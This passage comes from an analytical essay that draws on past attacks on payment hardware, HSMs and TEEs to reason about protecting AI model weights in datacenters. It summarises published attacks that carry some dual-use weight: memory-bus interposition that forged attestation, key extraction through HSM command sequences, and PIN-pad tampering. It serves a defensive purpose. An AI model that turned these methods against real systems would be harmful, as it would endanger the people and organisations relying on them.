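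The encryption that Blackwell does provide reduces performance only slightly. NVIDIA ran a model with 397 billion weights on eight-GPU Blackwell Ultra hardware and found that confidential computing reduced its output by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the workload. Hopper's designers had to choose between speed and encrypted links, but a developer using Blackwell has much less reason to leave the protection off.

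### Four cheap attacks on server memory

Main memory communicates with the processor over a set of wires called the memory bus. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, showed that an attacker watching these wires could learn which parts of memory a protected program was using. Published estimates put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. Four later studies did more for much less:

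- **BadRAM (2024)** broke the protection of AMD's TEEs with $10 of equipment, as SecurityWeek reported. Intel and AMD have since introduced software fixes.
- **Battering RAM (2025)** extracted protected data from both Intel and AMD servers with a circuit board that cost less than €50. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the work took place, says that the attack leaves no trace.
- **WireTap (2025)** extracted the key that Intel's SGX, an older type of TEE, uses for attestation. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the equipment cost less than $1,000.
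- **TEE.fail (2025)** also cost less than $1,000 and extended this kind of attack to newer servers with DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report that they extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines.

These prices don't include the researchers' skill or the cost of getting to the server. Even so, the old estimate of the equipment's cost was at least 170 times too high, and anyone who relied on it would have badly misjudged who could afford an attack.

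None of the four studies took weights from an accelerator, but TEE.fail matters for AI because it undermined attestation. With a stolen key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false statements that a machine was protected. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs unprotected. They could also present a genuine statement from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own, much as a relay attack on a payment card forwards genuine responses from a card that is somewhere else.

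*TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies a major cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Until the key changes, the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer who can't read the data can still tell when it repeats. An earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, varied the encryption each time it wrote to memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this protection on servers to expand the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. AI developers need these large memories.

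### Why Intel and AMD did not fix them

Intel said in its *TEE.fail* announcement (2025) that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. AMD gave the Battering RAM team the same answer.

The companies may be able to do little about processors already in use. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't change the memory encryption with a software update, so a real fix will need new hardware. AMD did release updates in December 2025 for a different flaw that software could help with. Exploiting that flaw also required physical access, and AMD considered the attack outside its threat model too.

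The position is reasonable for a company that owns its servers and trusts everyone who can touch them, but it poorly suits a customer who chose confidential computing to avoid trusting the server's operator. Chuang and colleagues found several cryptocurrency services in that customer's situation. Some let anyone with a valid attestation join, wherever the machine was.

The chip companies had stated what they assumed about the server's surroundings, which is part of what Drimer and colleagues asked of the payment industry. The services' designers then built systems that broke that assumption. Stating an assumption therefore helps only if the people who rely on it check that it holds for their own systems.

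By 2026, some of the affected services were adding checks on a machine's location. A customer can require proof that the processor is in a secure cloud datacenter, or accept only specific processors known to be in safe places. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related solution in which organisations vouch for machines. These measures could stop someone from using a compromised server at home to impersonate a protected one. But they also require customers to place some trust in the operator again, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. KU Leuven researchers mention maintenance staff and government surveillance as ways an attacker might get to a server inside a datacenter.

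This is a serious problem for the most valuable models, because RAND's top two security levels call for TEEs that resist physical attacks.

### Accelerators that don't have to trust their host

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two ways of delivering weights to an accelerator that has its own TEE. In one, the server's processor decrypts the weights inside its TEE and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, as in the procedure above. In the other, only the accelerator can get the decryption key. The rest of the server, called the host, passes along encrypted data it can't read.

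In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for the second design. The accelerator would have to block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and finish encrypting its results before restoring access. The host couldn't override this even with full administrator privileges. Each accelerator would also store its keys in a dedicated security component that the host couldn't access.

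Keeping the readable weights and their key inside the accelerator, and never in the server's main memory, would remove the main weakness that the memory-bus studies exposed. The developer would then depend on the accelerator's own attestation and physical protection, which would need equally close testing.

The draft separately requires encryption on all links between the accelerators in a Weight Enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explicitly left these links out of their 2025 design, which treated the accelerator as a single device connected to a host. The links still need protection, because an accelerator with fully protected memory could send readable weights to another accelerator. Under the draft, accelerators would also have to prove their identities to each other before exchanging data, without relying on the host.

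Connections between buildings need two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose the data. Even then, Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a long-distance connection can withstand attacks by the most capable states. They don't allow direct network connections between Weight Enclaves at different sites, and they require large transfers to travel on encrypted physical media.

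Current accelerators fall short of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell relies on the processor's TEE to isolate its memory and verify its code, so it can't protect the weights independently of the host. NVIDIA describes Vera Rubin's protected area as including 36 processors, which doesn't show that the GPUs could protect the weights without them. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, doesn't require developers to trust the processor. The SL5 task force says it's an open question whether accelerators that meet its requirements will be available in time.

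## Commands that give secrets away

An HSM has to respond to commands from the bank's computers, and its responses can reveal a secret even if an attacker never opens the case, disturbs the sensors or taps the cables. Sometimes each command works as designed, but several used together reveal the secret. In other cases, a software mistake lets an attacker take over the HSM.

A payroll system can leak through permitted commands too. Suppose its rules let managers see the average salary of any group of at least ten people, but nobody's individual salary. A manager asks for the average of ten colleagues, which is $60,000, then adds an eleventh person and gets $61,000. The eleventh person therefore earns

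11 × $61,000 − 10 × $60,000 = $71,000

Both requests followed the rules. The designers had considered what one answer could reveal, but not what someone could work out from two.

### Keys from an unopened IBM 4758

The IBM 4758's casing had the top FIPS rating, but Mike Bond and Richard Clayton extracted its keys without touching the sensors. Their November 2001 University of Cambridge paper, *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, explains that they made the card export every key held by IBM's banking software. They needed about 20 minutes of uninterrupted access to the card, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing.

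They also needed a permission to combine key parts. Banks divide important keys between several people, but one employee with that permission could carry out this attack alone.

Bond and Clayton blamed "specification level faults". IBM's programmers had correctly implemented a set of commands whose rules were unsafe, so testing each command against its specification would not have found the problem.

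IBM replied that the card's certification was unaffected, and the University of Cambridge researchers agreed. The certificate covered the hardware and its built-in software. Nobody had validated the banking software, which was older than the card and came free with it. The researchers complained that IBM's marketing obscured this, and that only a very knowledgeable buyer would understand what the certificate covered.

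IBM also called the attack infeasible in practice, because a bank following standard advice wouldn't let an insider run programs of their choice and copy the results. That is a weak defence, because banks buy the card partly to protect keys from their own staff. APACS said that British banks no longer used the IBM 4758 and now generated PINs randomly. Random PINs wouldn't have protected the other keys in the card. Several banks told the BBC's *Newsnight* that they didn't use the 4758, while others refused to comment.

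In February 2002, IBM released an update with a fix that separated entering parts of a key from checking the finished key, so that the person who checks it can't change it. Banks that wanted the update's other improvements without changing their procedures could switch the fixes off. Todd Arnold (2002) of IBM wrote on a security mailing list that nobody had reported a real attack using this method.

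### Fifteen guesses instead of 5,000

When a program submits a guessed PIN, a bank's HSM returns only whether the guess is right. With 10,000 possible PINs, a corrupt programmer who tried them in turn would need about 5,000 guesses on average. *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking* (Bond and Zieliński, 2003) describes an attack that reduces the average to 15.

The weakness was in a minor step of IBM's method for calculating PINs. When the HSM encrypts an account number, the result can contain the letters A to F as well as digits. Cash machine keypads have no letters, so the HSM uses a decimalisation table to replace each letter with a digit. With the usual table, 3F7C becomes 3572.

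Many HSMs let the calling program supply this table, because their designers didn't consider it sensitive. The usual table isn't secret, but replacing it changes what a "yes" or "no" from the HSM means. A "no" normally rules out one PIN, but with a specially chosen table it could rule out a large share of them.

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining possibilities, so finding one PIN among 10,000 takes at least about

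log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 answers

An average of 15 is close to that limit. At the 60 guesses per second that Bond and Zieliński considered typical, a half-hour lunch break allows 108,000 guesses:

108,000 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 22 PINs

108,000 ÷ 15 = 7,200 PINs

According to the published figures, an attacker could steal from about 7,000 cards instead of about 24. If each card had a £300 withdrawal limit, the possible theft would rise from £7,200 to £2.1 million, although Bond and Zieliński estimated that one person could withdraw only £30,000 to £50,000 of it per day.

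Banks had accepted some risk from guessing because 1980s HSMs needed at least ten minutes to find one PIN this way. They expected customers to report the missing money before a thief had collected many PINs. This reasoning assumed that finding a PIN took many guesses, and it failed once each guess could reveal far more. Auditors would also struggle to notice 15 extra checks among millions. An HSM can prevent this particular attack by accepting only an approved table.

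### An old weakness in a standard

Manufacturers may leave a weakness in place even after it is published. In 2003, Jolyon Clulow showed that some commands in PKCS #11, a standard command set used by many HSMs, could reveal keys. Twelve years later, the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini reported the same problem in SafeNet's Luna HSMs, according to *Everybody be cool, this is a robbery!* (Bédrune and Campana, 2019).

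The standard let a logged-in user make short keys from parts of a long one. A 256-bit key has far too many possible values for anyone to try them all, but a 16-bit piece has only 65,536. Guessing all 16 pieces separately takes at most

16 × 65,536 = 1,048,576 guesses

which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

SafeNet rated the problem "high" severity and switched the weak commands off by default. Its new owner, Gemalto, told CoinDesk (2015) that it knew of no thefts, partly because only a trusted computer could send commands to the HSM. That restriction can't be relied on to protect every HSM, since an attacker may take over the trusted computer first.

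### Fourteen flaws in one model

Bédrune and Campana worked for Ledger, a French company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency. They tested an HSM that plugs into a server, assuming that an attacker controlled the server but had no password for the HSM.

The researchers used fuzzing, an automated test that sends a device many slightly altered commands and looks for crashes. According to Ledger's summary, they found 14 vulnerabilities, one of which let them run their own code inside the HSM without logging in.

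The HSM encrypted its stored secrets under a single key, which its sensors would erase if someone moved or opened the device. But the HSM's own software needed to use that key, so the researchers' code could read it too. They recovered every secret in the HSM, including the administrators' passwords, without doing anything the sensors could detect.

A separate mistake in how the HSM checked updates let them replace its firmware, the built-in software. They could add a backdoor that survived later updates and make the HSM's random numbers predictable, so a bank that discovered the theft and generated new keys on the same HSM could have lost those too.

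The study took only a few weeks. The firmware ran a 2009 version of Linux and lacked common defences that make programming mistakes harder to exploit. Ledger pointed out that outsiders seldom test HSMs because they are expensive and usually kept in secure places.

Ledger called the attack remote, but the researchers ran it from the server that contained the HSM. They didn't have the network version of the product, so they couldn't tell whether an attacker could do the same from another computer.

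### What the manufacturers and Ledger said

Ledger did not name the manufacturer, but CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019) reports that on June 10, 2019, Gemalto identified the product as its SafeNet ProtectServer, whose flaws had already been patched. The HSM had a FIPS 140-2 level 3 certificate. CERT-EU, which handles computer security incidents for EU institutions, concluded that a certificate doesn't guarantee security and warned that some HSMs already in use could plausibly contain backdoors of this type.

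Entrust, another HSM manufacturer, had to reassure customers who feared that the attack would work on any HSM. Surdhar (2019), in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*, gave several reasons why its own products were safe:

| What Bédrune and Campana found | What Entrust said about its HSMs |
|---|---|
| Damaged commands could corrupt the HSM's memory | The HSM checks commands extensively, and the PKCS #11 software runs outside it |
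| Code added by customers had no isolation from the rest of the software | Customers' code runs in an isolated area without full privileges |
| The HSM could accept firmware that its manufacturer hadn't signed | The HSM accepts only firmware signed with Entrust's keys, which stay offline |
| An administrator could reinstall older, vulnerable firmware | The HSM refuses to go back to versions with reported vulnerabilities |

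These protections are sensible, but the list is Entrust's own account of its products. Surdhar, its chief security officer, also mentions outside testing as part of certification. Gemalto's HSM had passed outside tests too, although under a different standard.

Ledger did not want customers to give up on HSMs, and said in *A Note on Recent Research on HSM Security* (2019) that its findings "do not question the HSM model, but rather strengthen it". It had reported the flaws in the summer of 2018, and a patch followed a few months later. Ledger considered the main alternative, in which several computers jointly use a key that none of them holds in full, too immature to rely on alone. The company was not neutral, since it used HSMs itself and said it had strengthened them with what it learned.

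The flaws show that a customer can't tell from a certificate how careful an HSM's programmers were. This is a narrower version of Ledger's conclusion. The flaws came from careless programming and had known remedies, so they don't show that HSMs can't work.

### Key blocks and fewer commands

Some of the leaks happened because an HSM used a key for a purpose its owner hadn't intended. A key block prevents this by packaging the key with a description of its permitted use. Kisley (2022), in *X9.143 and PCI PIN Compliant Key Blocks*, describes the main parts:

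1. attributes that state what the key may do, such as encrypting PINs
2. the key itself, which the HSM encrypts
3. an integrity check that detects changes to the attributes.

An HSM that receives a PIN key in this form can refuse to use it for decrypting ordinary data. Key blocks also keep the parts of a key together. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Key Blocks 104* explains that a key can be longer than the piece of data an encryption method handles at once. The key is then encrypted in several pieces, which an attacker might rearrange or replace, but the integrity check exposes such changes.

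*Key Blocks 101* (Meissner, 2019) warns that a company without key blocks might not discover a breach for a long time, but the payment industry adopted them slowly. Each company shares keys with its neighbours on the payment route, so it can't easily change the format alone. The council added a requirement to use them in December 2014 and planned to enforce it from January 2018. It later divided the work into three phases, the last due in June 2023, more than 21 years after Bond and Clayton's attack. *Just Updated* (Goodspeed, 2022) says the council revised the dates again because of the pandemic.

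Key blocks would not have stopped the decimalisation-table attack, because the HSM was using the PIN key for its intended purpose, checking PINs. They would not have stopped Bédrune and Campana's attack either, because code running inside the HSM could ignore the key blocks' restrictions.

Removing unnecessary commands can help with a wider range of problems. IBM advised banks to disable the key-part loading service that Bond and Clayton had exploited, and SafeNet switched off its weak commands. Bédrune and Campana built a filter that inspects commands inside the HSM and rejects those the owner doesn't need or whose inputs look wrong. It protected against most of the flaws they had found, but it couldn't cover every command, and the HSM still had to decode some data before the filter could inspect it.

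The PCI Security Standards Council is also trying to make rules for handling keys more consistent. In October 2026, it introduced a Key Management and Operations standard for organisations that run systems using payment keys. According to the council's *Request for Comments* on the standard, it initially covers requirements from separate PCI programmes for PINs and encrypted card data.

### Checking commands in combination

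People find it hard to anticipate every combination of commands. An HSM with 30 commands has

30⁵ = 24.3 million

possible sequences of five, even before anyone chooses the inputs. Formal analysis uses a computer to search for dangerous combinations in a more systematic way.

*Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security Devices and Security APIs* (2024) analyzes a simplified version of the YubiHSM2, a commercial HSM. It represents each command as a logical rule stating what an attacker would learn by using the command with certain information. A program called ProVerif combines the rules to determine whether the attacker could ever learn a protected key and, if so, shows the steps required.

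*Reducing Protocol Analysis with XOR to the XOR-free Case* (2008) reports that a similar tool found another attack on IBM's banking commands. An intruder could obtain the key used to calculate PINs, even though the bank had divided a related key among three people. The researchers believed the attack was new, although experts had been studying the same commands for years.

A formal analysis can wrongly show that an HSM is safe if its rules leave out something the real device does. Most of the mistakes Ledger found were errors in how the software handled memory, which a model of this kind would not reveal. Laboratories therefore also need to test the software and read its source code.

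The payment standards address this problem less precisely than they address physical attacks. In its 2021 requirements for HSMs, the PCI Security Standards Council states that unexpected command sequences and wrong inputs must not make an HSM reveal sensitive information. The Council sets a minimum attack score for penetrating the case but none for this requirement, so the result depends on how thoroughly the laboratory looks for commands that leak secrets.

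HSMs must also check that firmware updates are authentic and delete any that fail. Version 5.0 of the requirements bans some weak methods of checking, according to the PCI Security Standards Council. Even a strong check may not be enough. After Gemalto fixed the flaw that Ledger found, Bédrune and Campana noted that an attacker could still exploit it by reinstalling an older version, which had a genuine signature.

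### The service that holds the key to the weights

Many of these lessons apply to the service that releases the key to a developer's encrypted weights. The service holds a small secret and needs only a few commands, such as those for checking a server's attestation, releasing the key, replacing the key and updating the list of approved software. A developer could remove everything else and formally analyse what remains.

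The analysis would have to include the people who can change the rules, since someone who can approve new software might get the key by approving a program that leaks it.

The two-person rule that Thiergart and colleagues propose also covers the keys that protect models. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must belong to the most trusted staff level. IBM's software for the 4758 also had commands meant to require several people, but one person could get the same result by another route, so a developer should check every route to the key.

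The key needs this care because 128 well-chosen yes-or-no answers could reveal a 128-bit key. Leaking a terabyte of weights the same way would take about three months, even at a million answers per second. Small leaks of the weights may therefore be tolerable if the developer limits the total data that can leave, but a small leak from the key service could expose everything the key protects.

### Composition attacks on accelerators

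An accelerator that holds readable weights takes commands from a host server about which programs to run and in what order. An attacker who controls the host could send it unsafe commands.

Thiergart and colleagues call the accelerator's version of the payroll problem "composition attacks." An attacker leaks data by combining operations that the developer has approved individually. The SL5 draft requires developers to prevent this and notes that current accelerators have no mechanism for doing so.

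It also requires accelerators to check a digital signature on all code before running it, including the small programs that perform individual calculations. This stops an attacker from adding their own program. But a signature shows only that the developer approved the code, so the check doesn't stop a composition attack, in which all the code is approved.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two further protections. In the first, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order. The Ascend-CC research design has demonstrated a version of this. An attacker could still start an approved task but couldn't rearrange its steps.

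The other approach is to combine many small operations into a few large ones, called fused kernels. The developer verifies that each kernel leaks nothing, either alone or together with the others. If a developer could replace 30 operations with three kernels, the number of five-step sequences would fall from 24.3 million to

3⁵ = 243

These numbers are invented, and real programs also vary in their inputs, but the example shows why larger units are easier to check. Fused kernels wouldn't require chipmakers to change their products, but developers would have to write and maintain more complicated software.

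Both protections depend on the firmware. The draft requires accelerators to reject any firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, even if the attacker has full control of the host. This requirement doesn't mention older signed versions, the gap that remained in Gemalto's HSM. A developer could close this gap by refusing to send weights to an accelerator whose attestation shows outdated firmware. The draft also calls for continuous checks of attestation and a log that reveals later changes, whereas NVIDIA's attestation normally happens only at startup.

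### Why research code is harder to restrict

A payment HSM needs only a few dozen fixed functions. Banks check and translate PINs in much the same way every day, so a manufacturer can spend years examining the same commands.

Running a finished model for users is the AI work that most resembles this. The calculations follow a regular pattern, and a developer might use the same software for weeks or months, so verifying a few fused kernels could be worthwhile even if it took a long time.

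Research is much less predictable. People who train models try new methods, and people who study how a model works need to inspect its internal calculations in ways nobody planned. Some of their programs need to read the weights. A list of approved operations might become incomplete within a day as researchers' needs change.

The SL5 draft deals with this by separating the two kinds of work. Inside the Weight Enclave, where only signed code can run, it bans interactive coding, in which a researcher writes and runs code a piece at a time. Experiments in the confined environments outside the enclave can use code that hasn't had a full human review.

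This arrangement protects the weights but slows some research. If each approval took a day, a researcher who normally tries ten small changes in an afternoon would need ten working days to try them one after another. Developers would be tempted to approve flexible tools that can run many different experiments, but a tool that can do whatever a researcher wants would be hard to prove safe. Reviewers would face more pressure as AI models wrote more of the code.

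Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether checks on task order or fused kernels are feasible for training, fine-tuning and running models, and for studying how they work internally. A developer could start with the software that serves finished models, where the payment industry's methods fit best. But researchers' copies of the weights would need equally strong protection, because a thief could take the model from either place.

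## Delivery, repair, inspection and shared keys

Someone can tamper with a payment terminal after it leaves the factory and before a customer uses it. Warehouse workers, couriers, shop staff and repairers all handle it, and criminals can pose as any of them. AI accelerators make a similar journey to the datacenter, and some later leave it for repair or scrap. An accelerator's built-in protections are of little use if someone altered it on the way.

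### Terminals altered before delivery

In 2008, Joel Brenner, the US National Counterintelligence Executive, warned that criminals had rigged hundreds of terminals in European shops. Finextra's *Fraudsters rigging Chip and PIN terminals to steal data* reports that he suspected a gang had tampered with them during manufacture in China and then resealed them perfectly. According to American Banker's *Chip and PIN fraudsters target our supermarkets*, the terminals sent card details over mobile phone networks to Lahore, Pakistan, and several turned up in British supermarkets.

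Inspectors could find no flaw in the seals, but the added parts made each altered terminal three to four ounces (about 85 to 113 grams) heavier, so MasterCard sent teams around Europe to weigh terminals.

The Independent quotes Brenner as saying that previously only a state's intelligence service could have managed such an operation. *I didn't want to* (2008), by the payments consultancy Consult Hyperion, is more sceptical and points out that the press called the altered terminals "undetectable" and then explained how to detect them. MasterCard's weighing campaign is good evidence that altered terminals existed. The evidence that the gang got into a factory is weaker, because the reports present this only as a suspicion, and someone might have added the parts in a warehouse.

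Tampering before delivery also undermines later inspections. A shop that photographs and weighs a terminal on arrival will record the altered version as normal.

### Bogus engineers and swapped PIN pads

In the other well-documented cases, criminals probably reached the terminals in the shop. In 2006, criminals took more than £1 million from customers of Shell petrol stations in Britain. Shaikh (2006), in *Police uncover £1m chip-and-pin fraud*, reports that they probably posed as technicians and hid devices in the terminals to copy cards' magnetic strips and record PINs. The terminals were supposed to shut down when someone tampered with them, but Sandra Quinn of APACS, the British banks' trade association, said this had "obviously failed".

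According to Finextra's *UK banks rocked by £1 million Chip & PIN card cloning fraud*, altered terminals were found at only three stations, but Shell stopped accepting PINs at all 600 stations it ran itself. Quinn said the problem was specific to Shell and its supplier, Trintech. Eighteen months later, Drimer and colleagues told APACS that terminals from two other manufacturers were vulnerable too.

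American criminals also replaced whole PIN pads, the terminals that customers use at the till. KrebsOnSecurity (2011) describes a 2010 fraud at Aldi supermarkets in 11 states. A consultant who worked on the case said criminals distracted staff long enough to swap the PIN pads for altered ones.

The following year, another ring replaced about 84 PIN pads in 84 shops of the craft-supply chain Michaels. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Southern California Men Each Sentenced to 60 Months in Prison* reports that the ring stole 94,000 card accounts. The two men had obtained 952 cloned cards and travelled to Northern California to withdraw as much cash as they could. Dissent (2021), in *Thief Who Swiped 94,000 Credit Card Numbers At Michaels Stores*, reports that a third man was sentenced to 51 months in prison ten years after the thefts, and that the ring had stolen more than $600,000.

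Michaels (2011) found signs of tampering in fewer than 90 PIN pads, about 1% of its total, but removed 7,200 others as a precaution. In 2012, the bookshop chain Barnes & Noble found one altered PIN pad in each of 63 shops and likewise disconnected every PIN pad in nearly 700, according to Engadget's *Over 60 Barnes & Noble locations victims of PIN pad tampering* (2012).

Michaels therefore replaced about 86 apparently sound PIN pads for every one the criminals had swapped. This was practical because PIN pads are cheap and customers could pay by card at the register in the meantime. An AI developer would find it much harder. At MIRI's estimate of $4 million per rack of 72 accelerators, a developer with 100,000 accelerators would spend about $5.6 billion to replace them all.

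Good records might let a developer that suspects tampering replace fewer accelerators. In Dark Reading's *Barnes & Noble Probes PIN Keypad Hack*, the security researcher Gunter Ollmann argues that one altered PIN pad per shop didn't "smell of a supply chain problem". If criminals had altered a batch at the factory or distribution center, some shops would probably have received several. A developer that knew each accelerator's batch, delivery route and repair history could look for similar patterns and isolate only the machines that shared the suspicious step.

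### What shops must inspect, and what staff notice

The card industry's main answer to swapped terminals is requirement 9.5 of PCI DSS, its rules for organisations that handle card data. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires shops to do three things:

- **Keep a list** of every terminal's make, model, location and serial number.
- **Inspect the terminals** periodically for tampering and substitution. Since March 31, 2025, shops have had to set the frequency through a formal analysis of their own risks.
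- **Train staff** to check the identity of anyone who comes to repair a terminal, and to report suspicious behavior.

The council suggests comparing terminals with photographs, or marking their cases with ultraviolet ink so that a replacement case stands out. It also warns about criminals who arrive in work clothes with toolboxes. Others post a "new" terminal to the shop with instructions to return the old one, sometimes with the postage paid. Staff should phone the maintenance company or supplier before they let anyone touch a terminal or install a new one.

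A serial-number check might catch a crude swap like the one at Aldi. It wouldn't catch a terminal that was altered before delivery but has the right number, or a tap like the one Drimer and colleagues fitted to the Ingenico without leaving an external mark. The check also relies on the shop being honest.

The frauds give some indirect evidence that staff often miss tampering. Michaels (2011) dated its customers' exposure from February 8 to May 6, so staff in more than 80 shops worked beside fake PIN pads for up to 87 days. American Banker's *Michaels Terminal Fraud Woes Not Unique* reports that law enforcement officials and banks contacted the company in early May. In Britain, a gang that altered petrol station terminals operated for nine months and caused losses of £725,000, according to Finextra's *Chip and PIN fraud gang members jailed*.

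Staff may also have looked away because, as Drimer and colleagues note, banks advise merchants not to look at a terminal while a customer is using it. They describe how a thief could exploit this by swapping a jeweller's wireless terminal for a lookalike that accepts fake cards.

Frequent inspections can still help if each one has only a modest chance of success. Suppose a shop inspects its terminals every *T* days, and each inspection has a probability *p* of finding a fake. A fake installed at a random time lasts on average

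*T*/2 + (1/*p* − 1) × *T* days

If weekly inspections always detect tampering, a compromised terminal is caught after 3.5 days on average. If only one inspection in four detects it, the average is 24.5 days. The Michaels ring collected about 1,080 card numbers a day, so its expected total would have been about 3,800 in the first case and 26,000 in the second, instead of 94,000.

For weights, which a thief could copy within hours, the most important inspection is the one before the developer loads them.

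### One key for many terminals

Physical tampering at Shell and Michaels exposed the customers who used the altered terminals. When many terminals share a key, opening one terminal can put all of them at risk.

Security Research Labs, a German security company, described such a case in 2015. German terminals mostly used two protocols, ZVT to exchange messages with the cash register and Poseidon to exchange messages with the company that processes the payments. CIO's *Poor security decisions expose payment terminals to mass fraud* reports the researchers' estimate that about 80% of German terminals used ZVT. Both protocols relied on secret keys that many devices shared.

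The researchers bypassed the protection on their own test terminals and extracted a key for signing messages. According to Motherboard, they found that every terminal from the same payment processor used that key. Only an identification number distinguished the terminals, and shops print that number on every receipt. An attacker with the shared key could impersonate another shop's terminal and issue refunds at that shop's expense.

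The German banks' association doubted that such attacks would happen. Its spokesman said in PYMNTS's *Security Flaw Found In German Banks’ Retail Payment Systems* that attacks on magnetic stripes didn't work on chip cards, which Germany had relied on since 2012. That objection applies to the research on stealing PINs and stripe data, but not to the refund attack, in which the criminal impersonates a terminal and doesn't need a copy of anyone's card.

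Shared keys also undermine the certification scores for attacks on terminals, because a thief who has a shared key doesn't need to repeat the attack on the other terminals that use it. If extracting the key cost $100,000 and 10,000 terminals used it, the attack would cost $10 per terminal.

Security Research Labs recommended switching off refunds and similar functions in the short term, then giving each terminal its own key. The DUKPT system goes further by using a new key for each transaction. The benefit depends on which payments the thief wants to attack:

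| How the terminals use keys | Other terminals | Earlier payments on the opened terminal | Later payments on the opened terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All share one key | Exposed | Exposed if the thief recorded them | Exposed |
| Each has one permanent key | Safe | Exposed if the thief recorded them | Exposed |
| Each uses a new key for every payment | Safe | Safe | Exposed until the owner replaces the keys |

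None of these arrangements helps a customer who types a PIN into a fake terminal, because the fake can record the PIN before encrypting it.

### How two people load one key

Even a unique key is unsafe if the person who loads it keeps a copy. Dual control prevents this by splitting the key into components. The bank generates two random strings of the same length and combines them digit by digit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. With four binary digits instead of 128, the calculation might be

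0110 combined with 1011 gives 1101

Someone who knows only the first component, 0110, has learned nothing about the key. Each of the 16 possible keys corresponds to a different second component, and all 16 are equally likely.

Splitting a key between two people doesn't protect it if one of them sees both components or if they collude. The device that combines the components must also be genuine, because a fake would receive both. A bank that loads keys into a terminal therefore needs to know where the terminal has been, even if its staff handle the components carefully.

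In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest the same kind of split to enforce the two-person rule. They also quote NIST's advice to rotate the people who share these duties, which makes collusion harder.

### A separate identity for each accelerator

The draft requires each accelerator to sign its attestation with its own identity key, which the manufacturer could, for example, set with electronic fuses.

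Unique keys improve on the German terminals only if the service that checks attestations distinguishes between chips. If the service accepts any genuine chip, a thief needs the key from just one, wherever it is. TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel machines and exploited this kind of trust to pass off unprotected machines as protected ones.

A developer could fix this by combining the identity keys with the payment industry's device list. It would record each accelerator's public key, serial number and location on delivery, and send weights only to accelerators on the list. An accelerator can prove that it has the matching private key, which is more reliable than checking a serial number on a label because labels are easy to copy. The draft requires an inventory of suppliers and their products, so a list of individual accelerators would go beyond its requirements.

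The manufacturer would still hold some shared secrets. Anyone who stole its firmware signing key could produce malicious firmware for every accelerator that accepts that key, so the key needs dual control at least as much as a bank's master key does. The draft doesn't specify whether a manufacturer may keep copies of the identity keys. A store of those copies would be as dangerous as the base key for a fleet of terminals. Manufacturers could avoid this by having each chip generate its own key and never release it.

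### Testing accelerators on arrival

Thiergart and colleagues require developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. Testing a sample is a good way to find design faults, which affect every chip, but it is much worse at finding a few altered accelerators in a large delivery.

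IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that drew on 21 experts, describes frontier clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. For a delivery of 100,000, and assuming that the test always recognises an altered accelerator, the chances are:

| Altered accelerators | Chance that a random sample of 1,000 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95,000 |
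| 10 | 10% | 26,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 300 |

The Michaels ring replaced about 1.2% of the chain's PIN pads with fakes, so inspectors who closely examined 100 pads at random would have had a 69% chance of finding at least one. A thief who wants a model's weights may need to alter only a few accelerators, which random checks would be more likely to miss.

Attestation is automatic, so a developer could run it on every accelerator instead of just a sample. Physical inspection takes longer. The draft calls for inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. If X-raying one accelerator took ten minutes, X-raying 100,000 would take almost 17,000 hours. Ten X-ray machines could do this in under a year of normal working hours, although someone would still have to recognise a suspicious image.

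The developer can also make the attacker's job harder by choosing the accelerators for a Weight Enclave at random from a larger delivery. If the enclave needed 5,000 out of 100,000, each altered accelerator would have a 5% chance of being chosen.

Equipment other than accelerators also needs checking. IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling and power systems before installation. It considers components made in China especially risky, but says those made elsewhere may also be vulnerable. The SL5 draft extends the main contractors' security requirements to their subcontractors and asks developers to look into their suppliers' suppliers.

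### Repairs, returns and scrap

Posing as an engineer should be much harder in a datacenter than in a petrol station, because a guarded building has few entrances and its staff can know in advance who is coming and why. The SL5 draft requires one of the most trusted employees to accompany outside technicians the whole time, and the developer to log everything the technicians do.

Escorts for repairs seem affordable even for a large fleet. If 1% of 100,000 accelerators needed a repair each month and each repair took an hour, the escorts would work 1,000 hours a month, or about six full-time jobs. But the staff at Aldi were present when the criminals swapped the PIN pads, so the escort has to understand the repair well enough to notice if something is wrong.

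Parts that leave the building need rules too. Convenience Store, a British trade magazine, reports that criminals may steal terminals, alter them and put them back, or take discarded equipment to recover stored data. PCI DSS requires organisations to destroy electronic media that held card data, or to make the data unrecoverable.

The SL5 draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and it has no specific control for repairs or discarded parts. Its designers plan to build the full standard on existing US government requirements. In the meantime, the payment rules suggest a procedure for each type of part:

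- **Storage drives** may still hold weights. If the weights are encrypted, the developer can erase the key, and it can shred the drive as well.
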